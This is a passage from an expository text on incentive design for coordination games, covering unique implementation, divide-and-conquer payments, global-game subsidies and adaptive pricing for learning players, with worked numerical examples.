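| Both at (6, 4) | 11 | 7 |
| Only this user cuts back from (6, 4) | 12 | 8 |
| Both at (5, 2.5) | 18.75 | 12.5 |
| Only this user makes up the total from (5, 2.5) | 21.13 | 16 |

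At (6, 4) neither workshop gains by cutting back, so it is an equilibrium. But (5, 2.5) is still an equilibrium, because a workshop that made up the missing 2.5 units alone would spend more on the extra nuisance than it got back from the bonus and the lower penalty. Both workshops prefer (6, 4), but like the neighbours with the stuck car, neither gains by moving there alone. The coordinator could remove the (5, 2.5) equilibrium with larger bonuses, at a higher cost.

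The bonuses do not determine a unique split either, because any division of the 10 units that gives user 1 between about 5.76 and 6.48 is also an equilibrium. But the bonuses cost the coordinator 16, whereas subsidies of 6 and 8 per unit without a fixed fee cost 68. The coordinator also needs only one meter, so the users gain nothing by booking their use under each other's names.

Laboratory experiments, mostly with students, broadly support the theory, according to Segerson. Charges proportional to the group's pollution usually work better than fixed bonuses or penalties. Some participants free ride even when the group meets its target. Letting people talk helps them coordinate, but under some schemes, such as proportional subsidies, it also helps them collude. Field experiments with farmers, miners and forest users produced similar results. Evidence from real programmes is thinner. In a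 North Pacific trawl fishery, dividing the limit among cooperatives gave boat owners a stronger reason to manage their catch than a single limit for the whole fleet did.

### Whether the coordinator will keep its word

If the player doesn't choose the target, the coordinator may not want to do what it announced. In the example with the ellipse, suppose the player ignores the rule and chooses F = 0. The rule then requires L = −10, which would raise the coordinator's cost to 125, compared with 25 if it does nothing. A player who expects it to do nothing will choose 0, and the rule will have no effect. Ho and colleagues knew of this problem and wanted to avoid threats so damaging to the coordinator that nobody would believe them.

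Promises have a similar weakness, since the coordinator would gain 16 by withholding the bonuses once the workshops had used their 10 units. In the partners' firm, if the takings came to 199, the partners would much rather share the money than hand it to the outsider. The outsider's temptation is worse, because it earns 20 when the partners succeed and 199 when they just fail. It could secretly pay one of them 100 to stop slightly early and still be 79 better off.

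A coordinator that deals with the same players repeatedly has a reputation to protect. Suppose a total of 10 is worth 20 a day more to the coordinator than a total of 7.5. After paying 16 a day in bonuses, it gains 4 a day. If it refuses to pay once, it saves 16, but the workshops stop believing its promises and go back to (5, 2.5). Keeping its word is worthwhile only if it expects the arrangement to last at least four more days, so reputation cannot support a large promise in a short relationship. Economists use the term relational contracts for agreements that rest on the value of future dealings, and Kvaløy and Olsen (2013), in *Teams and Tournaments in Relational Contracts*, analyse them for firms that see only a team's total output.

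A court can enforce a bonus by reading the meter and ordering the coordinator to pay. Courts are less useful for penalties that everyone involved would rather waive, as the partners would at 199. An outsider with a legal claim to the money can block such a waiver, but then the contract must also prevent the outsider from paying a partner to fail.

The coordinator can also choose rules that it would not mind applying. The player in the ellipse example would still choose 5 under a curved rule that stayed just outside the ellipse. If the player chose 0, this rule would require a response only slightly beyond −5 instead of −10, and the coordinator's cost would be about 50 instead of 125. That is still twice the cost of doing nothing. A regulator would be more willing to apply a charge for pollution above a baseline, because it receives money when the farms miss the target and owes nothing when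 they meet it.

The workshops' coordinator could do the same by replacing its bonuses with fines of 7 and 9 for missing a total of 10. The workshops' incentives would not change, and the coordinator would pay no bonuses. But user 2 would not sign the contract, because it loses by moving to (6, 4) unless somebody compensates it.

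## Paying enough to rule out the unwanted equilibrium

The workshops' bonuses of 7 and 9 made the target an equilibrium but left (5, 2.5) as another, and the scheme doesn't determine which one the workshops will reach. Many economists think a coordinator should not take this risk. They look for the cheapest payments that make the target the only equilibrium, a goal they call unique implementation.

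Ilya Segal's *Contracting with Externalities* (1999) analyses a coordinator that makes a separate agreement with each player when every agreement affects the others. Each agreement can also change what the other players would get by refusing. For example, user 1 gained by declining the subsidy once user 2 had accepted it. The paper assumes that the players settle on the equilibrium the coordinator likes best. Segal's *Coordination and discrimination in contracting with externalities* (2003) drops this assumption. The outcome then depends on whether a player becomes more or less eager to take part as others join.

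### The price of certainty

*Contracting for Coordination* (Halac, 2024) gives a small example in which two players each decide whether to join a project. The cost of joining is 1 per player if both join and 2 if only one does, and staying out costs nothing. The coordinator wants both to join and can pay them for joining.

If the coordinator pays each player 1, or slightly more, both joining is an equilibrium. But both staying out is also an equilibrium, because a player who joined alone would spend 2 and receive about 1. To remove it, the coordinator has to make one player willing to join alone, which takes just over 2. The other player then knows that the first will join, so just over 1 is enough for it. The total rises from 2 to 3. (The small extra amounts only ensure that nobody is indifferent.)

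Economists call this approach divide and conquer, and it extends to larger groups. Suppose there are five players, and joining costs 5 for a player who joins alone and 1 less for every other player who joins. If all join, each bears a cost of 1, so paying 1 each makes full participation an equilibrium at a total of 5. To make it the only equilibrium, the coordinator puts the players in order and pays each enough to join if everyone earlier in the order joins and everyone later stays out. The payments are 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, for a total of 15.

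No smaller payments for joining would guarantee full participation. For "nobody joins" to fail as an equilibrium, somebody must be willing to join alone, which takes a payment of 5. For "only that player joins" to fail, somebody else must be willing to join second, which takes a payment of 4, and so on. Nobody who has joined wants to leave, since each new participant lowers the cost for the others. Halac shows that the same holds for all games in which players become more eager to join as others do. With 100 players and the same pattern of costs, guaranteeing full participation takes 5,050 in total payments, while making it one equilibrium among several takes 100.

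These schemes are sensitive to small mistakes. If the coordinator underestimated the cost of joining alone at 4.8 and paid the first player 4.9, "nobody joins" would be an equilibrium again, and the whole project could fail. By contrast, the workshops' coordinator lost only part of its target when it misjudged user 2's nuisance.

A coordinator can also use this method to make the players worse off. Suppose a new supplier will enter a town only if both local shops are free to buy from it, and its arrival would be worth 10 to each shop. The existing supplier pays one shop 10 to sign an exclusive contract. The new supplier will now stay away whatever the second shop does, so the second shop signs for almost nothing. Together the shops lose 20 and receive about 10.

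### When the extra payment is unnecessary

All this depends on the players' actions being strategic complements. Suppose instead that joining costs a player 1 if the other stays out and 2 if both join, perhaps because they share a narrow loading bay. The coordinator must pay each player 2 just to make joint participation an equilibrium. A player willing to join for 2 when the other joins is even more willing when the other stays out, so joining is best either way and no other equilibrium exists. Halac proves that whenever one player's participation makes others less willing to join, the cheapest payments that support the target also rule out every other equilibrium.

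The per-unit subsidies belong to this case because the workshops' actions are substitutes, but the bonuses for reaching a total of 10 do not.

### Who should come first

If the five players are identical, the order doesn't affect the total, but one player still receives 5 and another receives 1 for doing the same thing. The coordinator could draw lots to set the order. Paying everyone the same would either cost more than 15 or leave another equilibrium.

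When players differ, their order affects the total payment. Ten players have more than 3.6 million possible orders, and Chan (2025), in *Weight-ranked divide-and-conquer contracts*, describes the general problem as intractable. *Subsidy design for better social outcomes* (2024) similarly proves that finding the smallest total subsidy is NP-hard for a family of cost-sharing games (no known method is fast for every large group).

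Bernstein and Winter (2012), in *Contracting with Heterogeneous Externalities*, solved a case in which each other participant adds a separate amount to a player's benefit. In a new shopping centre, for example, suppose opening alone would cost any shop 6. A department store would bring enough customers to be worth 5 to a small shop, while the small shop would be worth only 1 to the department store. If the coordinator starts with the department store, it pays the department store 6 and the small shop 1, a total of 7. If it starts with the small shop, it pays the small shop 6 and the department store 5, a total of 11. For each pair of players, the coordinator saves whatever the later one gains from the earlier one, so it prefers to put the player who gains more second. With three or more players, these preferences can form a cycle, so no order satisfies all of them.

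Halac describes a fundraising model, developed with Ilan Kremer and Eyal Winter, in which the order depends on the investors' size. A firm wants to raise 30 from two investors, one with 20 and one with 10. The probability that its project succeeds equals the share of the 30 it raises, and the firm can pay investors a return only if the project succeeds. The investors can earn 10% elsewhere. If both were sure to invest, a 10% return for each would be enough and would cost the firm 3.

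The firm can rule out failure by offering the larger investor enough to put in 20 even if the smaller investor puts in nothing. With only that 20, the project succeeds two times in three, so the firm has to offer 15%. The smaller investor then accepts 10% on 10, and the total cost is 4. Starting with the smaller investor would cost 5, because the firm would have to offer 30% on 10 and then 10% on 20. The wealthier investor therefore gets the better return. A single investor with all 30 would accept 10%, which costs the firm 3, so in this model it is cheaper to finance a project when wealth is concentrated.

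### Players in a network

Chan shows that connections alone are no reason for a coordinator to start with the best-connected people. Suppose Ann is friends with Bob and Carl, who don't know each other. Joining a messaging service costs each of them 2, and each gains 1 from every friend who joins. If the coordinator starts with Ann, it pays her 2 and the others 1 each, for a total of 4. If it starts with Bob and Carl, it pays them 2 each and Ann nothing, which is also 4. The totals match because each friendship reduces the payment to whichever friend comes later by 1.

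The best order depends on how much people value their contacts and how much their contacts value them. If Bob gained 1.5 from Ann's joining, the coordinator would put Ann before Bob, saving 1.5 instead of 1. In general, Chan divides the value each player places on others' participation by that player's importance to others, and the coordinator should start with the player whose ratio is lowest. Chan uses this to explain why Nora and Winter (2024) recommended starting with the best-connected players. In their model, people with more links value each one less.

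### Unequal bonuses for identical workers

In these examples the coordinator can see who has joined. In Eyal Winter's *Incentives and Discrimination* (2003), a firm sees only whether a project succeeds, so it can offer only a bonus for success. *Rank Uncertainty in Organizations* (Halac, Lipnowski and Rappoport, 2020) gives a version with two workers, in which the project succeeds only if both complete their tasks. A worker who makes an effort always completes the task. Suppose that one who shirks completes it half the time, and that effort costs 1.

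If the colleague works, a worker's effort raises the chance of success from a half to 1, so a bonus of 2 is enough. If the colleague shirks, effort raises it only from a quarter to a half, so the bonus has to be 4. The cheapest way to ensure that both work is to offer one of them 4 and the other 2. With three workers, the bonuses are 8, 4 and 2.

Winter (2024), in lecture slides also called *Incentives and Discrimination*, gives an example in which the three workers' costs of effort are 1, 1.00001 and 1.00002. The only optimal bonuses are then 8, 4.00004 and 2.00004, so the best-paid worker earns almost four times as much as the worst-paid, although their costs are nearly the same. The lowest-cost worker comes first because the first worker's bonus is 8 times their cost, while the last worker's is only 2 times theirs. Winter also proved that such schemes have to pay every worker a different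 bonus, even if the workers are identical, exactly when each additional person who works raises the chance of success by more than the previous one did.

Halac and colleagues found that the inequality depends on the workers knowing each other's bonuses. Suppose the firm secretly tosses a coin to offer worker 1 a bonus of either 4 or 2, and worker 2 knows only the odds. Worker 1 is certain to work for a bonus of 4, so worker 2 thinks worker 1 is at least 50% likely to work. Effort then raises worker 2's chance of success by at least 3/8, so a bonus of about 2.67 is enough to make worker 2 work. Worker 1 can infer this, and so works even for a bonus of 2. The bonuses total 5.67 on average (3 + 2.67), instead of 6.

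The firm can save more by keeping both workers uncertain about their places. In the limit, it offers each of them about 2.67, for a total of 5.33. Equal pay is then the cheapest policy for identical workers, as long as they can't prove to each other what they have been offered. If they can, the firm can't do better than 4 and 2, for a total of 6. Halac and colleagues suggest this may help explain why many firms discourage employees from discussing their pay.

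The firm must also commit to the coin toss. Without commitment, divide and conquer can be impossible when offers are secret. A player accepts the low payment only because it believes that another player received a high one, but if nobody can check the offers, the coordinator would rather make the low offer to everyone. Miklós-Thal and Shaffer (2017), in *Private contracting with externalities*, show that divide-and-conquer schemes cannot arise with private offers if players who receive an unexpected offer do not change their beliefs about the others' offers.

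In a draft paper on team incentives, Yuan describes a trilemma in which earlier contracts that rule out coordination failure sacrifice low cost, fairness or transparency.

Better measurement can also remove the extra cost. If the firm could see whether each task was completed, it could pay each worker a bonus of 2 for their own task, for a total of 4, and effort would be worthwhile whatever the colleague did. The extra information would not help a firm that accepted effort as one equilibrium among several, because bonuses of 2 for joint success also cost 4. In *Monitoring Teams*, Halac, Kremer and Winter find a similar contrast in a model where a firm can monitor groups of workers. A firm that insists on a unique outcome always uses all its monitoring capacity, while a firm that accepts several equilibria does not always do so.

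### Smaller and equal subsidies

Heijmans (2023), in *Unraveling Coordination Problems*, starts from nearly the same game as Segal but recommends almost the opposite. Identical players receive equal subsidies, and no subsidy is large enough to make a player join regardless of what the others do. Each subsidy covers the player's average loss from joining, assuming that every possible number of other participants, from none to all, is equally likely. In Halac's example the subsidy is 1.5, the average of 2 and 1. With five players it is 3.

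Both schemes cost the same in total, 3 for the two players and 15 for the five, because the equal subsidy is the average of the ranked payments. *Equity and Efficiency* (Heijmans, 2024) proves this more generally in the limit where players' uncertainty about payoffs becomes very small. Its subsidies are small for each player but no cheaper for the coordinator, provided the coordinator can charge players willing to pay to join.

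With a subsidy of 1.5 each, however, a player who joined alone would lose 0.5, so both staying out is still an equilibrium if the players know the costs exactly. Heijmans removes this equilibrium by assuming that they don't. Joining brings each player an extra amount x, positive or negative, which nobody knows when the coordinator sets the subsidies. Each player then receives a private, slightly inaccurate estimate of x. At this subsidy, joining alone yields x − 0.5 and joining together yields x + 0.5.

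1. A player whose estimate is above 0.5 joins whatever the other does.
2. A player whose estimate is just below 0.5 thinks that the other's estimate is about as likely to be higher as lower. There is therefore almost an even chance that the other will join for certain, which makes joining worthwhile.
3. Both players know this, so the cut-off falls slightly. A player just below the new cut-off reasons in the same way.
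4. The process ends at an estimate of 0, where an even chance of company makes joining and staying out equally good.

The same reasoning, starting from low estimates, shows that players with estimates below 0 stay out. So if x is slightly above 0, both players join, even if their estimates are almost perfect. Economists call such games global games.

Ruling out the unwanted equilibrium depends on the private errors. Suppose that x is 0.1 and the coordinator publishes it. Each player then knows x, knows that the other knows it, and so on. A player who joined alone would lose 0.4, so both staying out is an equilibrium again. Heijmans notes, as other researchers had before, that a coordinator who sets its policy after learning x may also reveal what it knows, which can bring back several equilibria.

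The argument also needs a wide range of possible values. If everyone knew that x could never exceed 0.4, nobody would want to join alone, and the argument could not start. And it takes many rounds of reasoning when the errors are small. If two players' estimates can differ by at most 0.01, each round lowers the cut-off by less than 0.01, so it takes more than 40 rounds to get from 0.5 to 0.1. Players may reach the same outcome without reasoning this way, and *Comparing Subsidies to Solve Coordination Failure* (Heijmans and Suetens, 2025) reports experiments in which subsidies that made joining the safer choice did better than divide and conquer.

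The table compares three schemes when x is slightly above 0.

| Payments | Total | Can both stay out in equilibrium if they know x exactly? | What they do with private estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 2 | Yes | Both stay out |
| 1.5 and 1.5 | 3 | Yes | Both join |
| 2 and 1 | 3 | No | Both join |

In theory, then, ranked payments work in more situations than equal subsidies at the same price. Chan's main result supports this. It covers games with a potential function, like the workshops' game, including versions in which some players' payoffs carry more weight than others'. In these games, ranked payments are the best choice for a coordinator that expects the players to reach the outcome with the highest potential, or that holds any more pessimistic belief. The main advantage of equal subsidies is fairness, which matters to a public body that has to treat identical people alike.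 Such a body can use equal subsidies at no extra cost if Heijmans's assumption about information holds.

The two approaches differ more on the stuck car. Divide and conquer requires a payment of just over 1 to one neighbour. For a project that needs both players, Heijmans's formula gives a subsidy equal to the cost of taking part minus half the benefit. Here that is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so neighbours who are slightly unsure of the payoffs should push without a bonus.

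Heijmans also warns against subsidies that are too large. In Halac's example, the players gain from joining together only if x is above 1. A subsidy of 0.5 each makes them join in exactly those cases. A subsidy of 1.5 each makes them also join when x is between 0 and 1, which leaves them worse off if the subsidy isn't counted. Paying the larger subsidy makes sense only if the coordinator has its own reasons for wanting the project.

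### Promises that cost nothing if players believe them

All these payments for joining depend only on what the player itself does. The coordinator can guarantee that everyone joins for much less if the payments can also depend on the others' choices. In Halac's example, the coordinator can promise each player just over 2 for joining alone and just over 1 if both join. Joining is then each player's best choice whatever the other does, so both join, and the coordinator pays about 2 in total instead of 3.

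Dov Monderer and Moshe Tennenholtz analysed such promises in *K-Implementation* (2004), where k is the amount the coordinator ends up paying. They proved that k is zero for any outcome that is already a Nash equilibrium in which no player randomises. For the stuck car, the coordinator promises slightly more than 1 to anyone who pushes alone. Pushing is now safe, so both neighbours push and the coordinator owes nothing. For other targets, k is the sum of what each player could gain by being the only one to abandon the target, which is 1 + 1 in Halac's example.

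Deposit insurance works in a similar way. A bank run happens when depositors withdraw their money because they expect others to do so. If the government promises to repay them whatever happens, they have no reason to run, and the government may never have to pay. *The Global Climate Game* (Heijmans, 2022) applies the idea to green technologies that become more useful as more people adopt them. Its proposed subsidies fully correct the network effect but cost the policymaker nothing in equilibrium.

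Chan notes that a coordinator that can write such contracts can usually get a unique equilibrium and keep all the players' gains. But in many real situations it can only make a separate agreement with each player. The coordinator also needs enough money for players to believe its promises. With 100 players whose costs follow the earlier pattern, it expects to pay 100. If only 50 joined, each would have a cost of 51, so the coordinator would owe 2,550.

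Guarantees can also encourage carelessness, for example when insured banks take more risks. Shen and Zou (2018), in *Intervention with Screening in Global Games*, propose a voluntary programme instead. Players have different private beliefs about whether the group will succeed, and only a small number with middling beliefs choose to join. Knowing that these players have joined makes others more confident, which makes still others more confident. Shen and Zou find that the programme can greatly reduce coordination failures while costing less than a guarantee and encouraging less risk-taking.

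### Paying once to move the group

A coordinator that deals with the same group every day may have to pay extra for certainty only once, if each player expects the others to do what they did the day before. In Halac's example, the coordinator pays 2 and 1 on the first day, and both players join. From the second day it can pay 1 each, because each player now expects the other to join. The coordinator pays the extra 1 only on the first day, on top of a daily cost of 2. For the five players, the extra cost is 10 and the daily cost is 5.

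If the target is an equilibrium without payments, the daily cost of keeping players there is zero. With the stuck car, one payment of just over 1 to one neighbour could start a habit of pushing together that lasts the rest of the winter. The workshops would go back to a total of 7.5 as soon as their subsidy ended, because their game has no other equilibrium without it.

The potential function gives the cost of the move. In Halac's example, the potential is 0 if nobody joins, −2 if one player joins and −3 if both do. This drop of 3 equals what the coordinator pays on the first day. Chan shows that this holds generally for complements when all the players have equal weight, so the order in which they join does not affect the total payment. For the stuck car, the potential goes from 0 to −1 when one neighbour pushes and then up to 1 when both do. Because the potential ends higher than it began,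 the coordinator could make a profit by paying the first neighbour 1 and charging the second almost 2 for a clear road. If the coordinator cannot charge anyone, it still has to pay the first neighbour 1 to push.

Once the coordinator has cut its payments, the old equilibrium is possible again, and a bad day could return the group to it. The coordinator can then pay the extra 1 again for a day. If this happened once a year, it would be cheaper than paying the extra 1 every day, unless one day without the project cost the coordinator more than 364.

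## Adjusting incentives while the players are still learning

Most of the schemes so far assume that the coordinator can work out in advance what outcome the players will settle on. But users take time to change their habits, and few could write down their own costs. Many control theorists and computer scientists therefore want the coordinator to start with a rough price, watch what the players do and adjust the price in response.

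### Raising the subsidy until the total is right

Suppose the coordinator wants a total of 10, knows nothing about the workshops' costs and reads their joint meter every evening. It could raise the subsidy whenever the total is below 10 and lower it whenever the total is above. If the subsidy and the workshops' choices ever stop changing, the total must be 10.

A coordinator who adjusts the subsidy too quickly can overshoot the target. Suppose that each day the workshops close a tenth of the gap to their new equilibrium, and the coordinator raises the subsidy by 2 for each unit the total is short of the target. The subsidy reaches 10 after two days, because the workshops have hardly moved, and nearly 24 after a week. The total overshoots to 12.2 on day 12 and later falls back to about 8.1. If the coordinator changes the subsidy by only 0.05 for each missing unit, the total never overshoots,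 but it is still only 9.6 after 90 days.

In *Incentive Design without Hypergradients*, Vasileiou and colleagues study such rules in general. The coordinator adjusts each price according to how its own objective depends on the players' actions, without needing to know how price changes shift the equilibrium. They prove that such a rule finds the best prices whatever learning method the players use, as long as the players' behavior reliably settles under any fixed prices and they respond faster than the coordinator adjusts. The coordinator must also know a safe range of prices in advance.

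### Slow prices and fast players

Maheshwari and colleagues apply the same idea to a coordinator that wants the lowest total cost and charges each player its externality. Both sides move in small steps:

players: new actions = (1 − γ) × old actions + γ × what their learning rule suggests

coordinator: new price = (1 − β) × old price + β × externality at the current actions

The coordinator never calculates an equilibrium. In the workshop example, it needs to know only the total, because the workshops' externality is 2 × (10 − total). If β is one half and the workshops have time to settle after each change, the subsidy rises from 0 to 2.5, then 2.81, then 2.85, close to the ideal 2.86. If the coordinator instead matched the current externality each time, the subsidy would go 0, 5, 1.25, 4.06, 1.95 and so on. These swings die out, but they would grow in a game where raising the subsidy by 1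 cut the externality by more than 1.

If the process comes to rest, it must do so at the best outcome. The argument has four steps.

1. At rest, each player's price equals its externality.
2. Added to the player's own marginal cost, this price makes the player face the group's full marginal cost.
3. The players are also at rest, so none can gain by changing its action. No single change of action can then reduce the group's cost.
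4. If the group's cost is a smooth bowl with a single lowest point, this can only be true at that point.

Getting to the resting point is harder. Maheshwari and colleagues let both step sizes shrink over time, with the coordinator's shrinking faster. For example, the players' step size γ could be k^(−0.6) in round k and the coordinator's step size β could be k^(−0.9). By round 100 the players close about 6% of their gap per round and the coordinator about 1.6% of its own. By round 10,000 the players' step size is about 16 times the coordinator's. The price is then almost constant while the players adjust, so the problem splits into two simpler ones, whether players settle under a fixed price and whether the price settles if players are always at equilibrium. For road networks, they prove convergence only from a starting point near the best tolls. For games in which neighbours in a network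 affect each other, they prove it from any starting point under conditions on the strength of the links.

The shrinking steps average out random errors, but they also make the coordinator react more and more slowly, which is a drawback if costs change from one season to the next.

Earlier methods mostly followed a gradient. The coordinator estimated how the total cost at equilibrium would respond to a small change in price, moved the price in the direction that lowered the cost, and stopped when the slope was zero. Maheshwari and colleagues give an example with two roads in which nearly all the stopping points of such a rule are inefficient. This can happen when one road's toll is so high that nobody uses it. A slightly different toll changes nothing, so the slope is zero and the coordinator leaves the toll alone. An externality price would fall, because an empty road delays no one.

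The method in *Incentive Design for Multi-Agent Systems* (Wei, Han and Fu, 2026) has a similar limit. It sets payments for independent followers, such as passengers on a ride-sharing platform, who each plan a sequence of actions. The method finds payments that no small change would improve, but they may not be the best possible. It also assumes that a follower with several equally good plans picks the one the coordinator prefers.

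### Designing and playing at the same time

Gradient methods are still useful when the coordinator cares about something other than total cost, such as the money it spends. In the obvious two-loop procedure, the coordinator sets a price, waits for the players to reach equilibrium, computes the gradient, changes the price and waits again, so most of the time is spent waiting.

A coordinator makes errors if it doesn't wait for the players to finish responding. Suppose the workshops' coordinator pays the subsidy itself and also loses 20 times the square of any shortfall below 10. The best subsidy is then about 4.71, which brings the total to 9.26. The workshops' first reactions suggest that each 1 of subsidy adds 0.583 units, but the effect after they finish adjusting is 0.375. A coordinator that relied on the first reactions would end up with a subsidy of 5.24 and pay too much.

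*Inducing Equilibria via Incentives* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2021; presented at NeurIPS 2022) describes a method that avoids both problems. In each round, the players take one step towards actions that currently pay better, and the coordinator takes one step along an estimated gradient. The exact gradient depends on how the equilibrium responds to the price. The formula for that response requires the equilibrium actions, which nobody knows yet, so the method uses the current actions instead. The estimate may be wrong at first, but its error disappears as the players approach equilibrium. With suitable step sizes, larger for the players than for the coordinator, the actions and the price converge together.

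For the workshops, the formula gives 0.375 from the first day, because their costs are quadratic and the response is the same everywhere. Using the formula requires more knowledge than an externality price does, because the coordinator has to know how each player's marginal cost changes with everybody's actions. Liu and colleagues also found that the method can fail if the players get too close to the edge of their range early on, for example if a route loses nearly all its drivers. They changed the learning step to keep players away from the edge. Their proofs cover games with one equilibrium, and they suggest adding a regularizing term to the players' costs in other games.

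### Learning the players' costs from their responses

A coordinator that knows only the general form of the players' costs can infer the details from their behaviour. At an equilibrium where a player's choice is not at either limit of its range, the player's marginal cost equals the subsidy per unit. Each subsidy the coordinator tries therefore gives it one equation for each player's unknown cost parameters.

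Suppose the coordinator assumes that each workshop's marginal cost is a constant plus a multiple of x1 plus a multiple of x2. This leaves three unknown numbers per workshop, so three trials are enough to find them.

| Subsidy to user 1 | Subsidy to user 2 | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 0 | 7 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The only coefficients that fit all three trials give −20 + 3·x1 + 2·x2 for user 1 and −20 + 2·x1 + 4·x2 for user 2. At the target (6, 4), these formulas give 6 and 8, the same prices as before, and the coordinator found them without asking the users about their costs.

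The coordinator has to vary its trials. If both users always received the same subsidy, x1 would always be twice x2, whatever the size of the subsidy. The coordinator could not then tell −20 + 3·x1 + 2·x2 from −20 + 4·x1, which fits that data equally well but gives a price of 4 instead of 6 for user 1. So a coordinator that always charges the price it currently believes is best may stop learning before it is right. But when it tries other prices only for information, the players respond to them and miss the target.

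In *A No-Regret Framework for Adaptive Incentive Design*, Vasileiou and colleagues propose a policy that switches between probing how players respond and steering them toward the target. The coordinator measures how much information it has gathered and compares this with a threshold that rises over time. When the measure is below the threshold, the coordinator sets random prices, observes the responses and updates its estimates by least squares. Otherwise, it sets the prices it estimates will produce the target outcome. It ignores any response at the edge of a player's range. If a workshop shuts down completely, for example, the coordinator learns only that the subsidy was too low.

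The number of probing rounds up to round t grows like t^(1/2) log t. If the constant factor were 1, the coordinator would probe in about 900 of the first 10,000 rounds (9%) and about 14,000 of the first million (1.4%).

Vasileiou and colleagues prove two rates for this policy:

- The squared error of the cost estimates shrinks like t^(−1/2). The error itself therefore shrinks like t^(−1/4), and halving it takes 16 times as many rounds.
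- The regret grows no faster than t^(1/2) log t. They define it by taking the gap between the social cost in each round and its lowest possible value, squaring it and adding up the squares.

Average regret per round therefore goes to zero, which is what "no-regret" means here. But squaring shrinks small gaps, so the guarantee for the unsquared gaps is weaker. Their sum grows no faster than about t^(3/4), apart from a logarithmic factor. A coordinator that probed more often would learn the costs faster but accumulate more regret.

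The rates assume that players reach equilibrium in every round, so only the coordinator is learning. The number of unknowns also grows quickly. With 20 players and marginal costs that can include terms up to degree three, each player has 1,771 unknown coefficients.

Hidden disturbances also bias least-squares estimates, however long the method runs. For example, if hot weather makes user 1 less willing to work, the coordinator sees low use and may blame the price. To remove the bias, the coordinator posts each probing price on three different days. Because the disturbances on different days are independent, it can combine two days' responses so that the bias cancels. It uses the third day to check that the price was informative. The rates stay the same.

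*Adaptive Incentive Design for Linear-Quadratic Dynamic Games* (2026) extends this approach to players whose current actions change the conditions they all face later, as when farmers draw water from one reservoir. The coordinator again learns the players' preferences from their noisy responses while steering them, and its estimates become exact in the long run.

### Steering players who only avoid regret

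All these methods need the players to settle at an equilibrium, or at least head for one. *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (Zhang, Farina and colleagues, 2024) assumes only that each player's average regret goes to zero, which many simple learning methods guarantee. A player's regret is how much more it would have earned by choosing the best single action in every round.

Players like this can end up at a bad equilibrium. For instance, the neighbours with the stuck car may both learn not to push. To get them to push, the coordinator can again promise to cover the loss of 1 for anyone who pushes alone, and add a small bonus for everyone who pushes. Pushing then gives a higher payoff than staying indoors, by at least the size of the bonus, whatever the other neighbour does.

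If each neighbour's total regret after T rounds is at most the square root of T, it can't fail to push very often, because each failure adds at least the bonus to its regret. A smaller bonus costs the coordinator less but allows more failures, each of which can require a compensation payment. Setting the bonus to T^(−1/4) balances the bonus payments against the compensation payments.

| Rounds | Bonus | Each neighbour fails to push in at most | Average payment to each, at most | Total paid to each, at most |
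|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 10% of rounds | 0.2 | 2,000 |
| 1 million | 0.032 | 3.2% of rounds | 0.063 | 63,000 |
| 100 million | 0.01 | 1% of rounds | 0.02 | 2 million |

The average payment shrinks towards zero, but the total keeps growing. Zhang and colleagues prove that no fixed total budget is enough, because for any such budget some no-regret players will stay at the bad equilibrium in all but a limited number of rounds. Whenever the coordinator offers enough to upset that equilibrium, these players take the money for a round and then go back. The single payment that got the neighbours pushing for a whole winter worked only because each expected the other to repeat yesterday's choice, and no-regret players need not expect that.

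Steering is harder when a game has several moves and the coordinator sees only the moves the players actually make. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, n hunters can cooperate to catch a stag or catch hares alone. To avoid paying once everyone cooperates, the coordinator can reward stag hunters only in situations that arise 1/n as often as those in which hunting hares is profitable. The reward therefore has to exceed n/2 times the normal stakes, so no fixed limit on payments works for every game. Steering is possible again if the limit may grow slowly with the number of rounds T. However, the errors and average payments shrink only like T^(−1/8), so halving them takes 256 times as many rounds.

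Zhang and colleagues assumed that the coordinator knows the players' payoffs. *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (2025) shows how it can learn them by varying the payments. The main obstacle is that players respond to past payoffs as well as current ones. A player who learned last week that an action was bad may avoid it long after a payment has made it good, so the coordinator can infer little about current payoffs from current behaviour. The coordinator therefore combines payments with signals, and needs about 1/ε² rounds to learn the payoffs to within ε.

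In *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games*, Yorulmaz and Başar (2026) study a coordinator that knows the rules of the game and its own objective but not the players' payoffs, and that sees only how each round was played. It learns the payoffs, calculates the best equilibrium and steers the players to it, all at the same time. Over T rounds, the distance from that equilibrium shrinks at nearly T^(−1/4), and average payments shrink at nearly T^(−1/8). Zhang and colleagues had left open whether this was possible. The result depends on players keeping a separate memory for each "context" that the coordinator announces, so that they start each new context with no past habits. Real customers might not behave this way.

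Vanishing payments are enough to steer players to a target only if it is an equilibrium of the original game. In *A Soft Inducement Framework for Incentive-Aided Steering of No-Regret Players*, Yorulmaz, Velicheti and colleagues (2025) ask whether information can replace money for other targets. They study two investors who don't know whether conditions are good or bad, and a coordinator who knows and can publish a signal.

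Suppose that good and bad conditions are equally likely, and that when both players invest, each gains 3 in good conditions and loses 4 in bad ones. Each would lose 0.5 on average, so neither will invest alongside the other. The coordinator promises to announce "good" whenever conditions are good and also in three quarters of the bad cases. After hearing "good", an investor's average gain is zero, so announcing "good" in slightly fewer bad cases makes investing worthwhile. Both then invest in nearly 87.5% of rounds without any payment.

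To get them to invest in every round, the coordinator must also pay each of them 4 in the remaining eighth of the rounds, or 0.5 per round on average. It could get the same result by publishing nothing and paying each of them 0.5 every round. Yorulmaz and colleagues prove more generally that some targets need a constant payment per round, with or without information.

A signal before the first round can tilt the players towards the right action. If it raises a player's initial probability of choosing that action from 50% to 90%, the upper bound on the distance from the target, which holds with 95% probability, falls by about 28%. The reduction is proportional to the bound, so it matters most in an emergency, when the early rounds count.

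### Moving the players together

Sometimes the players get stuck because each adjusts alone. Krishnan K.S. and colleagues give an example in which two players share the payoff

5 − |x1 + x2| − 0.1·(x1² + x2²).

The best outcome is (0, 0), where both players earn 5. Suppose they are at (4, −4), where both earn 1.8. If player 1 moves from 4 to 3, it saves 0.7 on the last term but loses 1 on the middle term, and player 2 faces the same trade-off. Both would earn 3.2 at (3, −3), but neither gains by moving there alone. Players who take turns choosing their best response therefore stay at (4, −4). The same is true at any point where x2 = −x1 and both numbers are between −5 and 5.

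The sharp corner in |x1 + x2| causes the trouble. Krishnan K.S. and colleagues prove that if the shared benefit is smooth, as it is for the workshops, and their small regularizing term is included, taking turns leads to the highest point of the potential function.

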